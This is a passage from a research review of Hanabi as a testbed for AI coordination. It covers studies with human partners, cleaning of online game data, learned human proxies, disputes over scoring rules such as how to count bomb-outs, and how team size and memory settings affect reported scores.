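Human partners, unlike the programs in cross-play, bring habits from earlier groups, written guides and ordinary conversation, and may change those habits as they get to know a teammate. An agent's compatibility with programs carries over only partly to people. Fukushima and colleagues note that Other-Play agents scored higher with people than ordinary self-play agents did, but in a later study people rated such agents poorly as teammates.

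### Why scores with people are hard to collect

In 2019, Bard and colleagues wanted to compare their programs with human players but instead used hand-written bots that follow human-style conventions. Testing people requires recruiting players and collecting enough games before they tire. Online records avoid that problem but are biased. Bard and colleagues looked informally at online game rooms and noticed that people often quit once a perfect score is out of reach, so the average score of finished games overstates how well people play.

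People playing in person can also read a partner's gaze and hesitation, so a human team may outscore a team of programs without reasoning any better about the cards.

Records of online games need cleaning. In February 2026, Fukushima and colleagues downloaded the 1,500 most recent standard two-player games from hanab.live and could replay 1,475 of them. Of these, 420 (28%) stopped before the end, including 44 in which nobody had played a card. Some players may have lost their connection or run out of time, so 28% is an upper limit on the share of games that people abandoned on purpose.

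Many of the players were also bots. Of the 1,055 finished games, 457 included moves by a bot that the researchers could identify by name. They then dropped the plays of 29 more accounts that behaved like bots. Some of these accounts came in pairs with identical timings between games, and one had a bot's version number in its game notes. This left only 425 games with at least one human play. The filtering may have removed a few real people, but without it much of the supposedly human data would have come from bots.

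Average scores for human pairs depend on choices such as how to score lost games. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points on hanab.live. The 425 screened games averaged 18.5, with a standard deviation of 9.6, when lost games counted as zero.

Laboratory data can be lopsided too. In 2017, Markus Eger and colleagues published 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three programs. Two participants made 53% of the human plays, while the median participant played two games. An average over plays mostly reflects those two people, so Fukushima and colleagues also report results that count every participant equally.

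### Team score and opinion of the partner

A study with people can measure both the team's score and the person's opinion of the partner. In 2019, Claire Liang and colleagues asked people whether their teammate had been a human or a program, and collected 246 completed surveys. One program used implicature, meaning that it relied on what a hint suggests beyond its literal content. Of the people who played with it, 41% thought it was human, while 24% of those who played with a comparison program did.

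In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues compared rule-based and learned partners. According to Fukushima and colleagues, teams scored about the same with either, but people preferred the rule-based one. The result did not show whether people would dislike any learned partner or only the ones available then.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) later ran a much larger experiment, described in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, and analysed the games of 241 people. Each person played four two-player games with one program and four with another, without knowing which programs they were. The researchers discarded the first game of each block as practice. Participants received five dollars plus a dollar for each point of their average score. After each block they rated the partner on questions such as whether they trusted it, understood its intentions and felt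 that it understood theirs. The researchers added six answers into a teamwork rating with a maximum of 35.

Off-belief programs, which are trained by reinforcement learning, received some of the highest ratings. The rule-based SmartBot and an Other-Play program received similar ratings this time, so the people in the study did not object to learned partners as such.

The team's score predicted people's ratings poorly. The correlation between the two was 0.20 when a bot that moved at random was left out, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A program's average score with unrelated programs had a correlation of only 0.05 with its rating, which could easily be chance. The Other-Play program and a similar one called Any-Play had the highest averages of this kind, above 16 points, but people rated both low.

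Participants could also press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable". In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the program played a card, the program already had enough information to show that the card would not fit. In self-play, a program may deliberately lose a life to send its partner a signal, as the Bayesian Action Decoder does, but a person who doesn't know what the signal means sees only a mistake.

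Siu and colleagues estimate that a program's rating falls by nine points for every additional 1% of moves in which it discards a card it knows to be playable. The data support this figure only weakly, because no program except the random bot made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves, and the seven programs behind the estimate differed in many other ways.

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked 94 students to play two games with another person, two with the rule-based program Piers, and two with a Rainbow program that had learned the game by playing with Piers. The students then rated how cooperative each partner seemed on a scale from 1 to 6, using statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The human partners averaged 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4.

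Students' ratings of people and Piers differed by only 0.23 standard deviations, and the difference may not reflect how the partners played. The researchers told the students whether each partner was a person or a program after the games but before the questionnaire, so knowing this may have changed the ratings. It can't explain why Piers was rated 1.22 standard deviations above Rainbow, because the students were told that both were programs. Rainbow had trained with a single partner whose habits no student shared, so its low rating is weak evidence about learned programs in general.

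### How people read different partners

Sidji, Smith and Rogerson catalogued several habits of human Hanabi players in *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, a qualitative study published in 2023 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Fukushima and colleagues see an overlap between this catalogue and the habits that may explain their own figures, such as playing the newest card, hinting only at cards that the team will eventually play, and inferring something from the timing of a hint.

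The researchers call the measure described earlier, the literal failure rate of the cards people play minus the actual failure rate, the convention gap. They also applied it to the 2,040 games from 2017, in which the software picked a partner at random for each game. Outer, one of the three programs, plays cards that are certain to be safe given the information it has, and gives hints that add information, regardless of how the person might act on them. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action from the person. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as requests to play or discard.

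| Partner | Literal failure probability of the cards people played | Actual failure rate | Failure rate of the safest-looking card in the same hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person (hanab.live) | 31.4% | 5.3% | 15.6% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 23.0% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 35.8% |

The last column helps separate what the partner put into the hints from what the player got out of them. On each turn, the researchers identified the card least likely to fail on a literal reading of the hints and checked whether it would have failed. People playing with people did much better than this cautious choice, so they were using something besides the literal hints to pick a card. People playing with Outer did barely better than the cautious choice.

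People took about the same literal risk with all three programs. They apparently treated Outer's hints as invitations to play, although only 43.5% of the cards it pointed out were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When a person's next move after a hint was to play a card, the card failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional. Each of the 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full.

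Plays of cards that no hint had pointed to show how badly a human convention can misfire with programs. Human pairs made 484 such plays. A literal reading of the hints predicts that 68.5% would fail, but only 22.3% did. People playing with the programs made 778, with a predicted failure rate of 72.2% and an actual rate of 84.3%. One plausible explanation is that people saw signals that the programs had not sent. These plays are few, though, and could also include guesses by people who had no better move.

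The largest gap was with Full, but people averaged 12.1 points with Intentional, the highest of the three when a lost game counts as zero. Full took risks on its own turns and 15.4% of its plays failed, while Intentional hardly ever played a card it was unsure about.

The comparison with human pairs is less reliable than the one among the three programs. The human pairs came from a site whose users study conventions, and they may have communicated through chat or timing as well as hints. The people who played with Full, Intentional and Outer were all in one study and used the same interface.

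### Training a stand-in

Collecting new human games for every agent is slow, so researchers train human proxies, programs that learn from recorded human games to play the human's part. For the largest public effort, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players all followed the H-Group conventions, which the site's community publishes, but used different parts of them depending on their skill.

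The researchers began with behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's move from everything that person had seen so far. The clones imitated people well, but an unusual move could lead them to a position unlike any in the records, where their next move might make things worse. When clones played with copies of themselves, the two-player versions lost all three lives in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player versions in 76% and 66%.

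The researchers then let each clone improve by playing with itself, using IPPO, but penalised it for drifting away from human habits. The training minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone, proxy)

where L is the usual IPPO loss, D measures how far the proxy's probabilities for each move are from the original clone's in the same position, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The four finished proxies used weights between 0.1 and 0.3. They lost all three lives in at most 0.34% of games, and the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points.

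In a separate series of runs, the starting clone predicted people's moves correctly 67% of the time. After training, accuracy was 33% with no penalty and 63% with the penalty at λ = 0.2. The program trained without the penalty scored higher than the clone when it played with itself, but did badly when paired with the clone. It had evidently replaced the human conventions with its own.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies against the human records in several ways:

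- In two-player games that they had kept out of training, both proxies picked the same move as the person 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones. The three-player proxies managed 43% and 44%.
- On average, people knew 44% of the two facts (colour and number) about each card they played in two-player games. The proxies knew 43% and 44%.
- People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token, and the proxies on 45% and 48%.
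- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, the proxies followed the H-Group conventions 88% of the time.

Matching averages are weak evidence, since two players can hint equally often and mean different things by their hints. The move predictions are better evidence, but they cover positions that people reached while playing with other people. None of the checks had a proxy play with a person, which the researchers call the ultimate validation and leave for future work.

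The training games also appear to be a selected sample. The two-player games averaged 23.09 points and the lowest score was 1, so the set contains no games in which the team scored zero by losing its third life. In the hanab.live sample of Fukushima and colleagues, which still included bots at that stage, 292 of the 1,055 finished games ended that way. A proxy trained on the larger set learned from teams that nearly always did well.

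### Why the proxies stay on a server

Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, to encourage methods that can learn from little human data. They did not release the proxies, because a developer with a copy could train an agent with it for millions of games until the agent had learned its quirks, and a high score would then show only that the agent fitted that program. Instead, the proxies run on a server. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games per player count.

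In an optional second task, the agent predicts people's moves in games that nobody outside the team has seen. The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the agent gives a high probability to the move the person made.

| Two-player entry | Average score with the proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
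| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| IPPO | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The off-belief program came first without using any human games. The "best response" entry trained with a partner program that had learned to imitate the players in the released games. When that partner was instead trained on the full dataset, the same method averaged 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies scored with one another. So the method works with enough human data, but 1,000 training games were not enough.

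The clone made the best predictions in the table but had by far the lowest score, while the off-belief program predicted people less well and scored ten times as much. This is partly because the task tests what the agent itself would do in the person's seat, and a good teammate does not need to play like its partner. An agent could also have an accurate model of its partner that is separate from its own policy, and this loss would not measure that model.

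### High-scoring agents with human-like bots

In November 2026, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* tested how well reinforcement-learning agents and programs written by language models play with human-like partners. The partners were the pair of two-player proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot, which the Hanabi community wrote by hand and the researchers set to follow the first level of the H-Group conventions. A game scored zero if the players lost their third life.

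| Training method | With itself | With other runs | With the human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with a large entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

All four methods averaged above 24 in self-play, so none of the agents is a weak player. The large entropy bonus again nearly closed the gap between runs, but it did not improve the score with the proxies. Plain IPPO scored two points higher with them, though its standard error of 1.54 is too large to say that it is better.

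The two off-belief rows give a second reason not to choose agents by cross-play between runs. The level 6 program did better than the level 4 program in that kind of cross-play, but scored almost five points less with the human proxies. The two programs also used different learning algorithms, so the extra levels may not have caused the lower score.

Every agent's score dropped sharply with the Will-Hanabi bot. An average near 5 suggests that most games ended in zero, because a team that scores zero in three games out of four and 20 in the fourth averages exactly 5. The bot averaged 21.05 when paired with a copy of itself, so it isn't a poor player.

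The proxies and the Will-Hanabi bot are both meant to represent players who use the H-Group conventions, yet the level 4 off-belief program scored 19.70 with the proxies and 5.19 with the bot. The proxies may be easier to play with because self-play training taught them to recover from odd positions, while a hand-written bot may apply its own reading of a hint whatever the partner meant. Scores with real players could fall between these two or outside them. Only games with people would show which stand-in represents them better.

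### A partner that does not learn

One objection to proxies is that they average over many players and do not learn between games. If half the players on the site would discard in a given position and half would hint, a clone gives each move a probability of about one half, although any one player may always do the same thing. A proxy's network weights also stay the same from game to game, while a person who misreads a partner's hint in one game may read it correctly in the next. Tests with proxies could therefore underrate an agent that is strange at first but easy to learn.

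Dizdarević and colleagues reply that a network with fixed weights can still change its behaviour. The network takes in the whole history of the game, so after an unexpected move it can allow for a partner with different conventions. It can do this only within a game, and only as far as its training covered such partners, who rarely appear in the records of H-Group players. The researchers accept that the adaptation is one-sided, since their challenge requires the agent to adjust to the partner.

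The stronger argument for using programs as partners is that testing with people takes much more time and effort. Siu and colleagues needed 241 people, for 30 to 90 minutes each, to obtain 1,446 scored games, or about 180 for each of their eight programs. A single run on the server gives 1,000 games with a partner that never tires or quits, and another laboratory can test its own agent with the same partner a year later.

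Scores with the human proxies are not perfectly repeatable. Level 4 off-belief programs averaged 21.04 with the proxies in 2025 and 19.70 in November 2026. The proxies' average with one another also changed, from 22.76 to 23.80, so the two tests probably differed in some detail of the setup. Differences of about a point between papers may therefore not be meaningful.

There is some indirect evidence that proxies rank agents as people do. Off-belief programs scored well with the proxies and received some of the highest ratings from Siu and colleagues' participants, while Other-Play programs scored poorly with the proxies and received low ratings. But this compares scores with opinions, which were only loosely related in Siu and colleagues' study, and the two studies used different Other-Play programs.

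## Scoring rules and rule variants

Researchers agree on most of Hanabi's rules but not on how to score a bomb-out, a game that ends when the team loses its third life. The published rules, which Baffier and colleagues reprint, give the team zero. Bard and colleagues also give zero, but they note that much of the earlier research counted the cards the team had played before the bomb-out. This choice can reverse the ranking of two agents, as can the choice between average score and perfect games as the measure of success.

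### What a bomb-out is worth

Suppose team A finishes every game with 14 points. Team B reaches 18 points in every game but loses its third life in 40% of them. If teams keep their points after losing the third life, B averages 18 and beats A by 4. If they score zero, B averages 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 and loses to A by 3.2. Under the zero-score rule, B would have to lose its third life in fewer than 22% of its games to beat A.

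The difference between the two averages depends on how often a team bombs out and how far it had got:

kept average − strict average = bomb-out rate × average points at the moment of a bomb-out

For team B, this is 0.4 × 18 = 7.2. The example favors B because a bomb-out ends the game early, usually with lower stacks than in a finished game. If B had only 8 points whenever it bombed out, its kept average would be 14, the same as A's.

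Fukushima and colleagues scored the same two-player games both ways.

| Team | Games | Strict average | Kept average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 425 | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| A person and a program | 2,040 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Two rule-based programs | 4,900 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Under strict scoring, teams of a person and a program score 3.5 points lower than pairs of programs (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.5). With kept points, they score 0.4 points higher, which is well within the margin of error. A researcher who saw only the kept scores would conclude that people and programs cooperate about as well as programs do with each other.

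The reversal occurs because the mixed teams bombed out in 57.4% of their games and the pairs of programs in 26.0%. By the formula above, the mixed teams had about 8.5 points on the table when they bombed out, and the pairs had about 4. In the games they finished, the mixed teams averaged about 17 points and the pairs about 14.5. These figures do not isolate the effect of the human player, because the programs that played with people were different from those in the simulated pairs.

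### Misread hints and lost lives

Bard and colleagues expected the scoring rule to matter little in self-play, where copies of one program cannot misinterpret each other's moves. Their experiments suggested that the rule mattered considerably in ad-hoc teams.

One reason is that a modest rise in misreadings causes a large rise in bomb-outs. Suppose a team acts on ten uncertain hints in a game and loses a life for each one it misreads. If the players read 99% of hints correctly, they almost never lose three lives. At 90% they bomb out in 7% of games, and at 80% in 32%.

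Results from self-play fit this account. The Bayesian Action Decoder's average was only a quarter of a point higher when teams kept their points. Fukushima and colleagues ran 500 self-play games with five rule-based programs, including Piers, and none ended in a bomb-out.

When pairs of programs played together in simulation, every bomb-out happened in a game that included Flawed. Flawed took part in 13 of the 49 pairings, so about 98% of its games must have ended in a bomb-out.

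This affects the evidence from the Essex experiment, where the predictor's clearest advantage was with Flawed. Walton-Rivers and colleagues added up the stacks whether or not the team had any lives left, so most of the points scored with Flawed probably came from games the team lost. Under strict scoring, the rule-based programs would probably have scored close to zero with Flawed, and the predictor's lead would have depended on how often its team finished with lives left. The researchers recorded the number of lives left after each game, but their results tables give only scores.

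Strict scoring hides differences between weak teams, since a pair that reaches 15 points before its third mistake scores zero, the same as a pair that loses three lives in its first few turns. For example, readers can't tell from the near-zero averages in the cross-play tables of Bard and colleagues which pairs came closest to cooperating.

Strict scoring also favours caution, which matters in a test of agent modelling. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit never loses a life, while one who tries to infer the partner's intentions will sometimes misplay. This may help explain why, in the 2017 games with people, the cautious Intentional agent had a higher average strict score than the Full agent, which acted on its reading of the person's hints.

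### Gambling on the last turn

The scoring rule also changes which moves are good. Suppose Alice has the last turn of the game. Her team has 18 points and one life, and she holds a card with a 30% chance of fitting. If teams keep their points after losing their last life, she should play it, because she gains 0.3 points on average. Under strict scoring, playing the card yields 0.3 × 19 = 5.7 points on average, while giving a hint or discarding keeps the 18.

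In general, with *s* points and one life left, a play on the final turn is worthwhile under strict scoring only if the chance that the card fits is greater than

*s* / (*s* + 1)

If a failed gamble loses all points, risking 18 points to gain one more is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above about 95%. If players keep their points, any chance above zero is enough. The same gamble may therefore be correct under one rule and terrible under the other, and an agent's willingness to take it has nothing to do with how well it models its partner.

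Piers's rule for an empty deck, which is to play whichever card is most likely to fit, is a milder gamble. Walton-Rivers and colleagues call it a "hail Mary" and based it on how people play when they have nothing left to lose. The rule applies only while the team has more than one life, so the gamble cannot itself cause a bomb-out. It makes sense under either scoring rule, unless a teammate who still has a turn is likely to lose the last life. Without the condition on lives, it would suit only a game in which teams keep their points after a bomb-out.

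Fukushima and colleagues found that the released code's test for an empty deck never succeeds while Piers still holds a card. If the 2017 study ran the same code, Piers never made this gamble in the experiment, and none of its points came from the rule.

A prompt can encourage the same behaviour. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models as players and let teams keep their points. When the deck ran out, they used the prompt to tell players that it was the final round and who would act last, partly to encourage that last player to take a risk instead of hinting or discarding. This is sound advice when teams keep their points, but under strict scoring a team on its last life should usually hint or discard.

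Scoring can also influence learning. Bard and colleagues suggest that separate Rainbow runs developed similar conventions partly because nearly all early games scored zero. If the programs had kept their points from failed games, they would have had some reason to prefer one failed game to another, and might have developed different conventions.

### Average score and perfect games

Researchers who score bomb-outs the same way can still disagree about which team is better. Bard and colleagues compared SmartBot with David Wu's FireFlower, which follows human-style conventions and searches two moves ahead. In the table, each program plays with copies of itself.

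| Players | SmartBot: average | SmartBot: perfect games | FireFlower: average | FireFlower: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.99 | 29.6% | 22.56 | 52.6% |
| 3 | 23.12 | 13.8% | 21.05 | 40.2% |
| 4 | 22.19 | 2.1% | 21.78 | 26.5% |

FireFlower, which Wu designed mainly to raise the chance of a perfect game, gets more perfect games than SmartBot for every team size but has a lower average score. With two players, SmartBot averages about 22.1 points in its imperfect games, and FireFlower about 19.9.

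SmartBot has a setting that involves the same trade-off. When it allows uncertain plays that may lose a life, SmartBot wins more perfect games but averages fewer points, except in two-player games, where both figures improve. Bard and colleagues therefore turned the setting on only for two-player games. A different choice would have changed SmartBot's results but not how it tracks its partners' knowledge.

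Near the top of the scale, methods with similar average scores can differ greatly in how often they score perfectly. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reports an average of 24.91 for its method and 23.81 for the Simplified Action Decoder, but the new method got a perfect score in 91% of its games and the older one in 41.45%. The new method lost an average of 0.09 points per game and the older one 1.19. The paper attributes the narrow gap in averages to the maximum score of 25, and adds that some deals make a perfect score impossible.

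The share of perfect games does not help compare low-scoring agents. The Rainbow programs never played a perfect game with four or five players, so this percentage would not distinguish them from players who moved at random. Agents paired with an unfamiliar partner also often have few or no perfect games, so their average scores and bomb-out rates are more informative.

Readers can compare the share of perfect games directly between studies that score bomb-outs differently. A game that ends on a third lost life can't also have five complete stacks, so the percentage is the same whether or not teams keep their points.

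### Hints that match no card

Bruno Bouzy's program, which combined search with a hat code, averaged 24.92 points in five-player games, slightly more than WTFWThat. This average depended on dropping the usual rule that a hint must match at least one card in the recipient's hand. The program got a perfect score in about 92% of its games.

Requiring each hint to match at least one card limits how many messages a code can rely on. If a teammate holds three red 1s and a red 2, the only legal hints are "red", "1" and "2". A hand with four different colours and four different numbers allows eight hints. Because a code has to work with any hand, WTFWThat uses only three signals per teammate, or twelve when there are four teammates.

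If Hanabi's rules allow hints that match no card, a player can always name any of the five colours or five numbers to any teammate. With four teammates, that makes forty possible hints, more than the game's 25 different cards. A single hint in a hat code could therefore tell every teammate exactly what one of their cards is. The players would need only arithmetic and a shared agreement to use the code, not theory of mind.

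The larger code added only 0.03 points to the best five-player average because WTFWThat was already within 0.11 of the maximum. It would probably help much more with two players, where WTFWThat does far worse and the larger code would raise the number of guaranteed signals from three to ten.

Empty hints also carry literal information. "You have no blue cards" rules out blue for every card in the hand, and a teammate may give this hint when no other would be useful. Allowing empty hints should therefore raise scores even for players who follow no code.

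Allowing hints that match no cards would make the number of legal hints the same for every hand. This would remove the small error that randomly chosen hints cause in the convention gap of Fukushima and colleagues.

### Other departures from the standard game

Some rule differences appear only in the game records. In the 2017 study of people and programs, the software let players discard when the team already had all eight information tokens, which the standard rules forbid. Fukushima and colleagues counted 1,375 such discards in 22.5% of the games, 549 of them made by people. The discard gained no token, but it let a player avoid giving a hint or playing a card. The software also let a program give itself a total of 15 hints across four games.

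These irregularities probably had little effect on comparisons among the three programs that played with people, because all three used the same software. They matter more when a researcher compares those scores with results from a program that enforces the standard rules.

Walton-Rivers and colleagues describe three other variants that add a multicoloured suit, but did not test them. In two, the new suit is a sixth stack, which raises the maximum score to 30. One of these two has just one copy of each multicoloured card, so a careless discard is more harmful.

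In the third variant, a multicoloured card counts as every colour, and players cannot give "multicoloured" as a hint. If Bob holds a multicoloured 2, a yellow 2, a blue 5 and a blue 3, a player hinting blue points to the first, third and fourth cards. Bob can recognise the multicoloured card only when someone also points to it as another colour, and he needs a third hint to learn its number. Conventions that rely on a colour hint to identify a card's colour would fail in this game, and dividing scores by the new maximum would not make them comparable with standard results.

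### Which rule each study used

Recent research on zero-shot coordination has often followed the strict rule, under which a bomb-out scores zero. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) and *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) both use it, as does the challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues built around human proxies.

Several language-model benchmarks instead keep the points earned before a bomb-out. Ramesh and colleagues do this and say they are following the earlier benchmarks SPIN-Bench and LLMArena. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* scores a bomb-out as zero, but reports that *LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the points.

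| Study | Points after a bomb-out | Detail that affects comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Osawa (2015) | Kept | No bonus token for a finished colour |
| Cox and colleagues (2015) | Makes no difference to the simpler code | No bomb-outs in a million games |
| Walton-Rivers and colleagues (2017) | Kept | Hints must match a card |
| 2018 competition | Kept | Scores average over two to five players |
| Bard and colleagues (2019) | Zero | Hints must match a card |
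| Foerster and colleagues (2019) | Both | Two-player Hanabi |
| *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) | Zero | |
| *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) | Zero | |
| Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) | Zero | |
| Agashe and colleagues (2025) | Kept | No bomb-outs reported for the best setup |
| Ramesh and colleagues (2026) | Kept | Prompt encourages risk on the last turn |
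| Fukushima and colleagues (2026) | Both | Games with people allowed discards at eight tokens |
| *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) | Zero | |

### Comparing scores across rules

A kept average can never be lower than the strict average for the same games, so studies that use different rules can sometimes be compared. If one team's strict average is higher than another team's kept average, the first team is ahead under both rules.

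*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports that its best program written by a language model averaged 21.93 with a copy of itself under strict scoring. The two earlier language-model studies reported 17.5 and 13.33 with kept points. Strict scoring could only lower those earlier figures, so the difference in scoring rules can't explain the newer program's lead.

A kept average that is higher than another study's strict average doesn't show which team would score higher under the same rule. If one study reports a kept average of 18 and another a strict average of 14, the first team could be team B from the example above, which falls to 10.8 under the strict rule, or a team that never bombs out, which would still average 18.

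Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting the two averages and the bomb-out rate. Readers can then work out a team's average score when it bombed out and its average in the games it finished. Bard and colleagues also recommend reporting a histogram of scores and the percentage of perfect games. Under strict scoring, the histogram's bar at zero shows roughly how often the team bombed out.

Rescoring old games under a different rule does not fully correct for the original one, because agents may have chosen their moves to suit it. A program that learned to gamble the last life for an extra point will look reckless under strict scoring, although it might have learned to be careful if its training had penalized losing every life. To compare agents fairly, researchers need to train or instruct them for the scoring rule before testing them.

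## Player numbers, memory, and how many games are played

Two studies can use the same rules and scoring and still report averages several points apart for the same agent, because researchers also choose the number of players, what the software remembers for the players, where the tested agent sits and how many games it plays.

### From two players to five

Bard and colleagues tested programs in every team size, with copies of one program in all the seats.

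| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTFWThat | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 | 23.3 |
| SmartBot | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 | 22.1 |
| ACHA | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 | 20.3 |
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 18.71 | 18.00 | 15.26 | 18.2 |

WTFWThat, which uses a hat code, has the lowest average of the four programs with two players and the highest with three or more. Its overall mean is also the highest, so that figure alone doesn't show the weak two-player result. ACHA scores 3.3 points higher than WTFWThat with two players and 8.1 points lower with five.

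Each extra teammate gives a hat code more signals, but larger teams make the game harder for players who hint about one hand at a time. The team starts with eight hint tokens whatever its size, so, as Sudhakar and colleagues point out, more people need hints from the same supply. Larger teams also run out of cards to draw sooner. Five players hold 20 cards at the start, which leaves 30 in the deck, compared with 40 for two players. A five-player team can discard at most 10 cards and still reach a perfect score, compared with 17 for a two-player team.

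These pressures only partly explain why the learning programs' scores fell. ACHA did better with four players than with three, and Bard and colleagues suspect that its training had stalled at a mediocre strategy for every team size except four. Forkel and colleagues later trained IPPO programs that averaged more than 24 points at every team size when playing with copies of themselves. The drop from 22.73 to 16.80 is therefore partly due to ACHA's training.

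The best strategy also changes with the size of the team. In *Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition*, Canaan and colleagues found that playing a card came before giving a hint in 19 of the 20 best rule lists they had evolved for teams of three or more, but in only 12 of the 20 best lists for two players. They suspect that a player in a two-player game should often hold back a playable card to warn a partner who may be about to discard something valuable, whereas in a larger team somebody else can give the warning. They do not claim statistical rigour for this comparison, but a program that switched between a two-player list and a list for larger teams did slightly better than a single list, averaging 19.32 instead of 19.07 with copies of itself and 11.65 instead of 11.50 with the seven partners from the Essex study.

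### One seat among several

In the Essex experiment, copies of a partner filled every seat but one. Weak programs in the remaining seat scored more as the team grew, and strong ones scored less. Flawed's score rose from 3.52 points with two players to 6.45 with five, while the score of the rule-based IGGI fell from 11.76 to 10.09. Walton-Rivers and colleagues explain that each added partner is on average better than a weak program and worse than a strong one.

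Piers beat the random player by 10.23 points with two players, 7.37 with three, 5.06 with four and 3.73 with five. These gaps are roughly proportional to the tested program's share of the seats, which falls from a half to a fifth. Although the programs are the same at every team size, the measured difference between them with five players is only a little over a third of what it is with two. If scores vary equally in both settings, a researcher needs about seven times as many five-player games to detect the difference.

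Averaging over team sizes combines these different scales and lets one team size decide the ranking. In the Essex study, Piers beat the predictor overall, but without the two-player games the predictor would have led by 11.53 points to 10.94.

Sudhakar and colleagues found that the gap between self-play and cross-play scores widened as they added players. They say this happened because, when every seat goes to a different agent, each agent has more unfamiliar partners on a larger team.

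### Four cards or five

Walton-Rivers and colleagues write that every player starts with five cards, but the published rules give only four cards each to teams of four or five. Dealing five cards to each of five players would leave 25 cards in the deck instead of 30. By the count that gave the limit of 29 hints for two players, the team could then give at most 17 hints on the way to a perfect score, instead of 22. Half the games in the study had four or five players.

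The software probably dealt the standard hands. Canaan and colleagues used a Java program by the same Essex researchers and dealt four cards each to the larger teams. They repeated the experiment for six of the programs, with 11,200 games each. Four of the six came within 0.14 points of their 2017 averages, including Piers, which scored 11.28 instead of 11.18. The other two, Outer and Flawed, scored about half a point lower. The two teams more likely wrote these programs slightly differently, since a different hand size would probably have changed the other programs' scores too. Goodman, whose competition entry ran on the same software, also describes hands of four or five cards depending on the number of players. This evidence is indirect, but it gives no reason to set aside the study's results for larger teams.

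Researchers can also create the non-standard game by accident. PettingZoo, a software library of games for multi-agent learning, deals five cards to each player unless the user changes the setting. The standard hand is four cards for teams of four or more, according to PettingZoo's current documentation, but the software does not adjust the hand size automatically. A researcher who raises the number of players to five and changes nothing else will test agents on a harder game than the standard one.

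### What the software remembers

By default, the Hanabi Learning Environment gives an agent a record of everything that past hints imply about each card. Suppose Bob tells Alice that only her first card is red and, a few turns later, that her second card is a 3. The record then shows the second card as a yellow, green, white or blue 3, because the earlier hint ruled out red. In PettingZoo's version, the record uses 35 bits per card: 25 for the identities still possible, five for a colour that a hint has named and five for a number.

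Without the record, Alice would have to remember both hints, work out what each one implied about the cards it did not mark, and keep track of which card was which as she drew new ones. Bard and colleagues removed this task because people tend to find it an uninteresting distraction and because their programs struggled with the game even with the record. Researchers who want to study memory can use a "minimal" setting that omits the record.

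The record contains only what the hints literally imply, not the reasons behind a partner's moves. If Alice can see both yellow 3s in Bob's hand, she still has to work out for herself that none of her own cards is a yellow 3. If Bob gave a hint three turns ago to signal that she should play her newest card, she cannot recover that signal from the record once she has forgotten when he gave the hint. Bard and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's one-move memory may have made conventions that span several moves harder to learn. But Rainbow's score of 20.64 points in two-player games also depended on the record, because the agent had no other way to retain older hints.

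The record covers the partner's cards as well, so Alice can look up what Bob has learned from hints about his own hand. Keeping track of that is part of agent modelling, and it can raise scores a lot. Walton-Rivers and colleagues rebuilt two of Osawa's programs, Internal and Outer, which follow the same rules except that Outer tracks the hints its partner has received and avoids repeating them. In 100 two-player games each, Internal averaged 10.12 points and Outer 13.83. The gain of 3.7 points is almost three times what Osawa's more advanced program gained by inferring its cards from its partner's moves. An agent that uses the default record gets this benefit without doing the tracking, so its score is evidence only of how it uses the information.

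Published scores do not always make clear which setting was used. The example code in PettingZoo's current documentation selects the minimal observation, but the software defaults to the full record. Two researchers who both believe they are using the standard setup could therefore be running different tests of memory.

### Seats and deals

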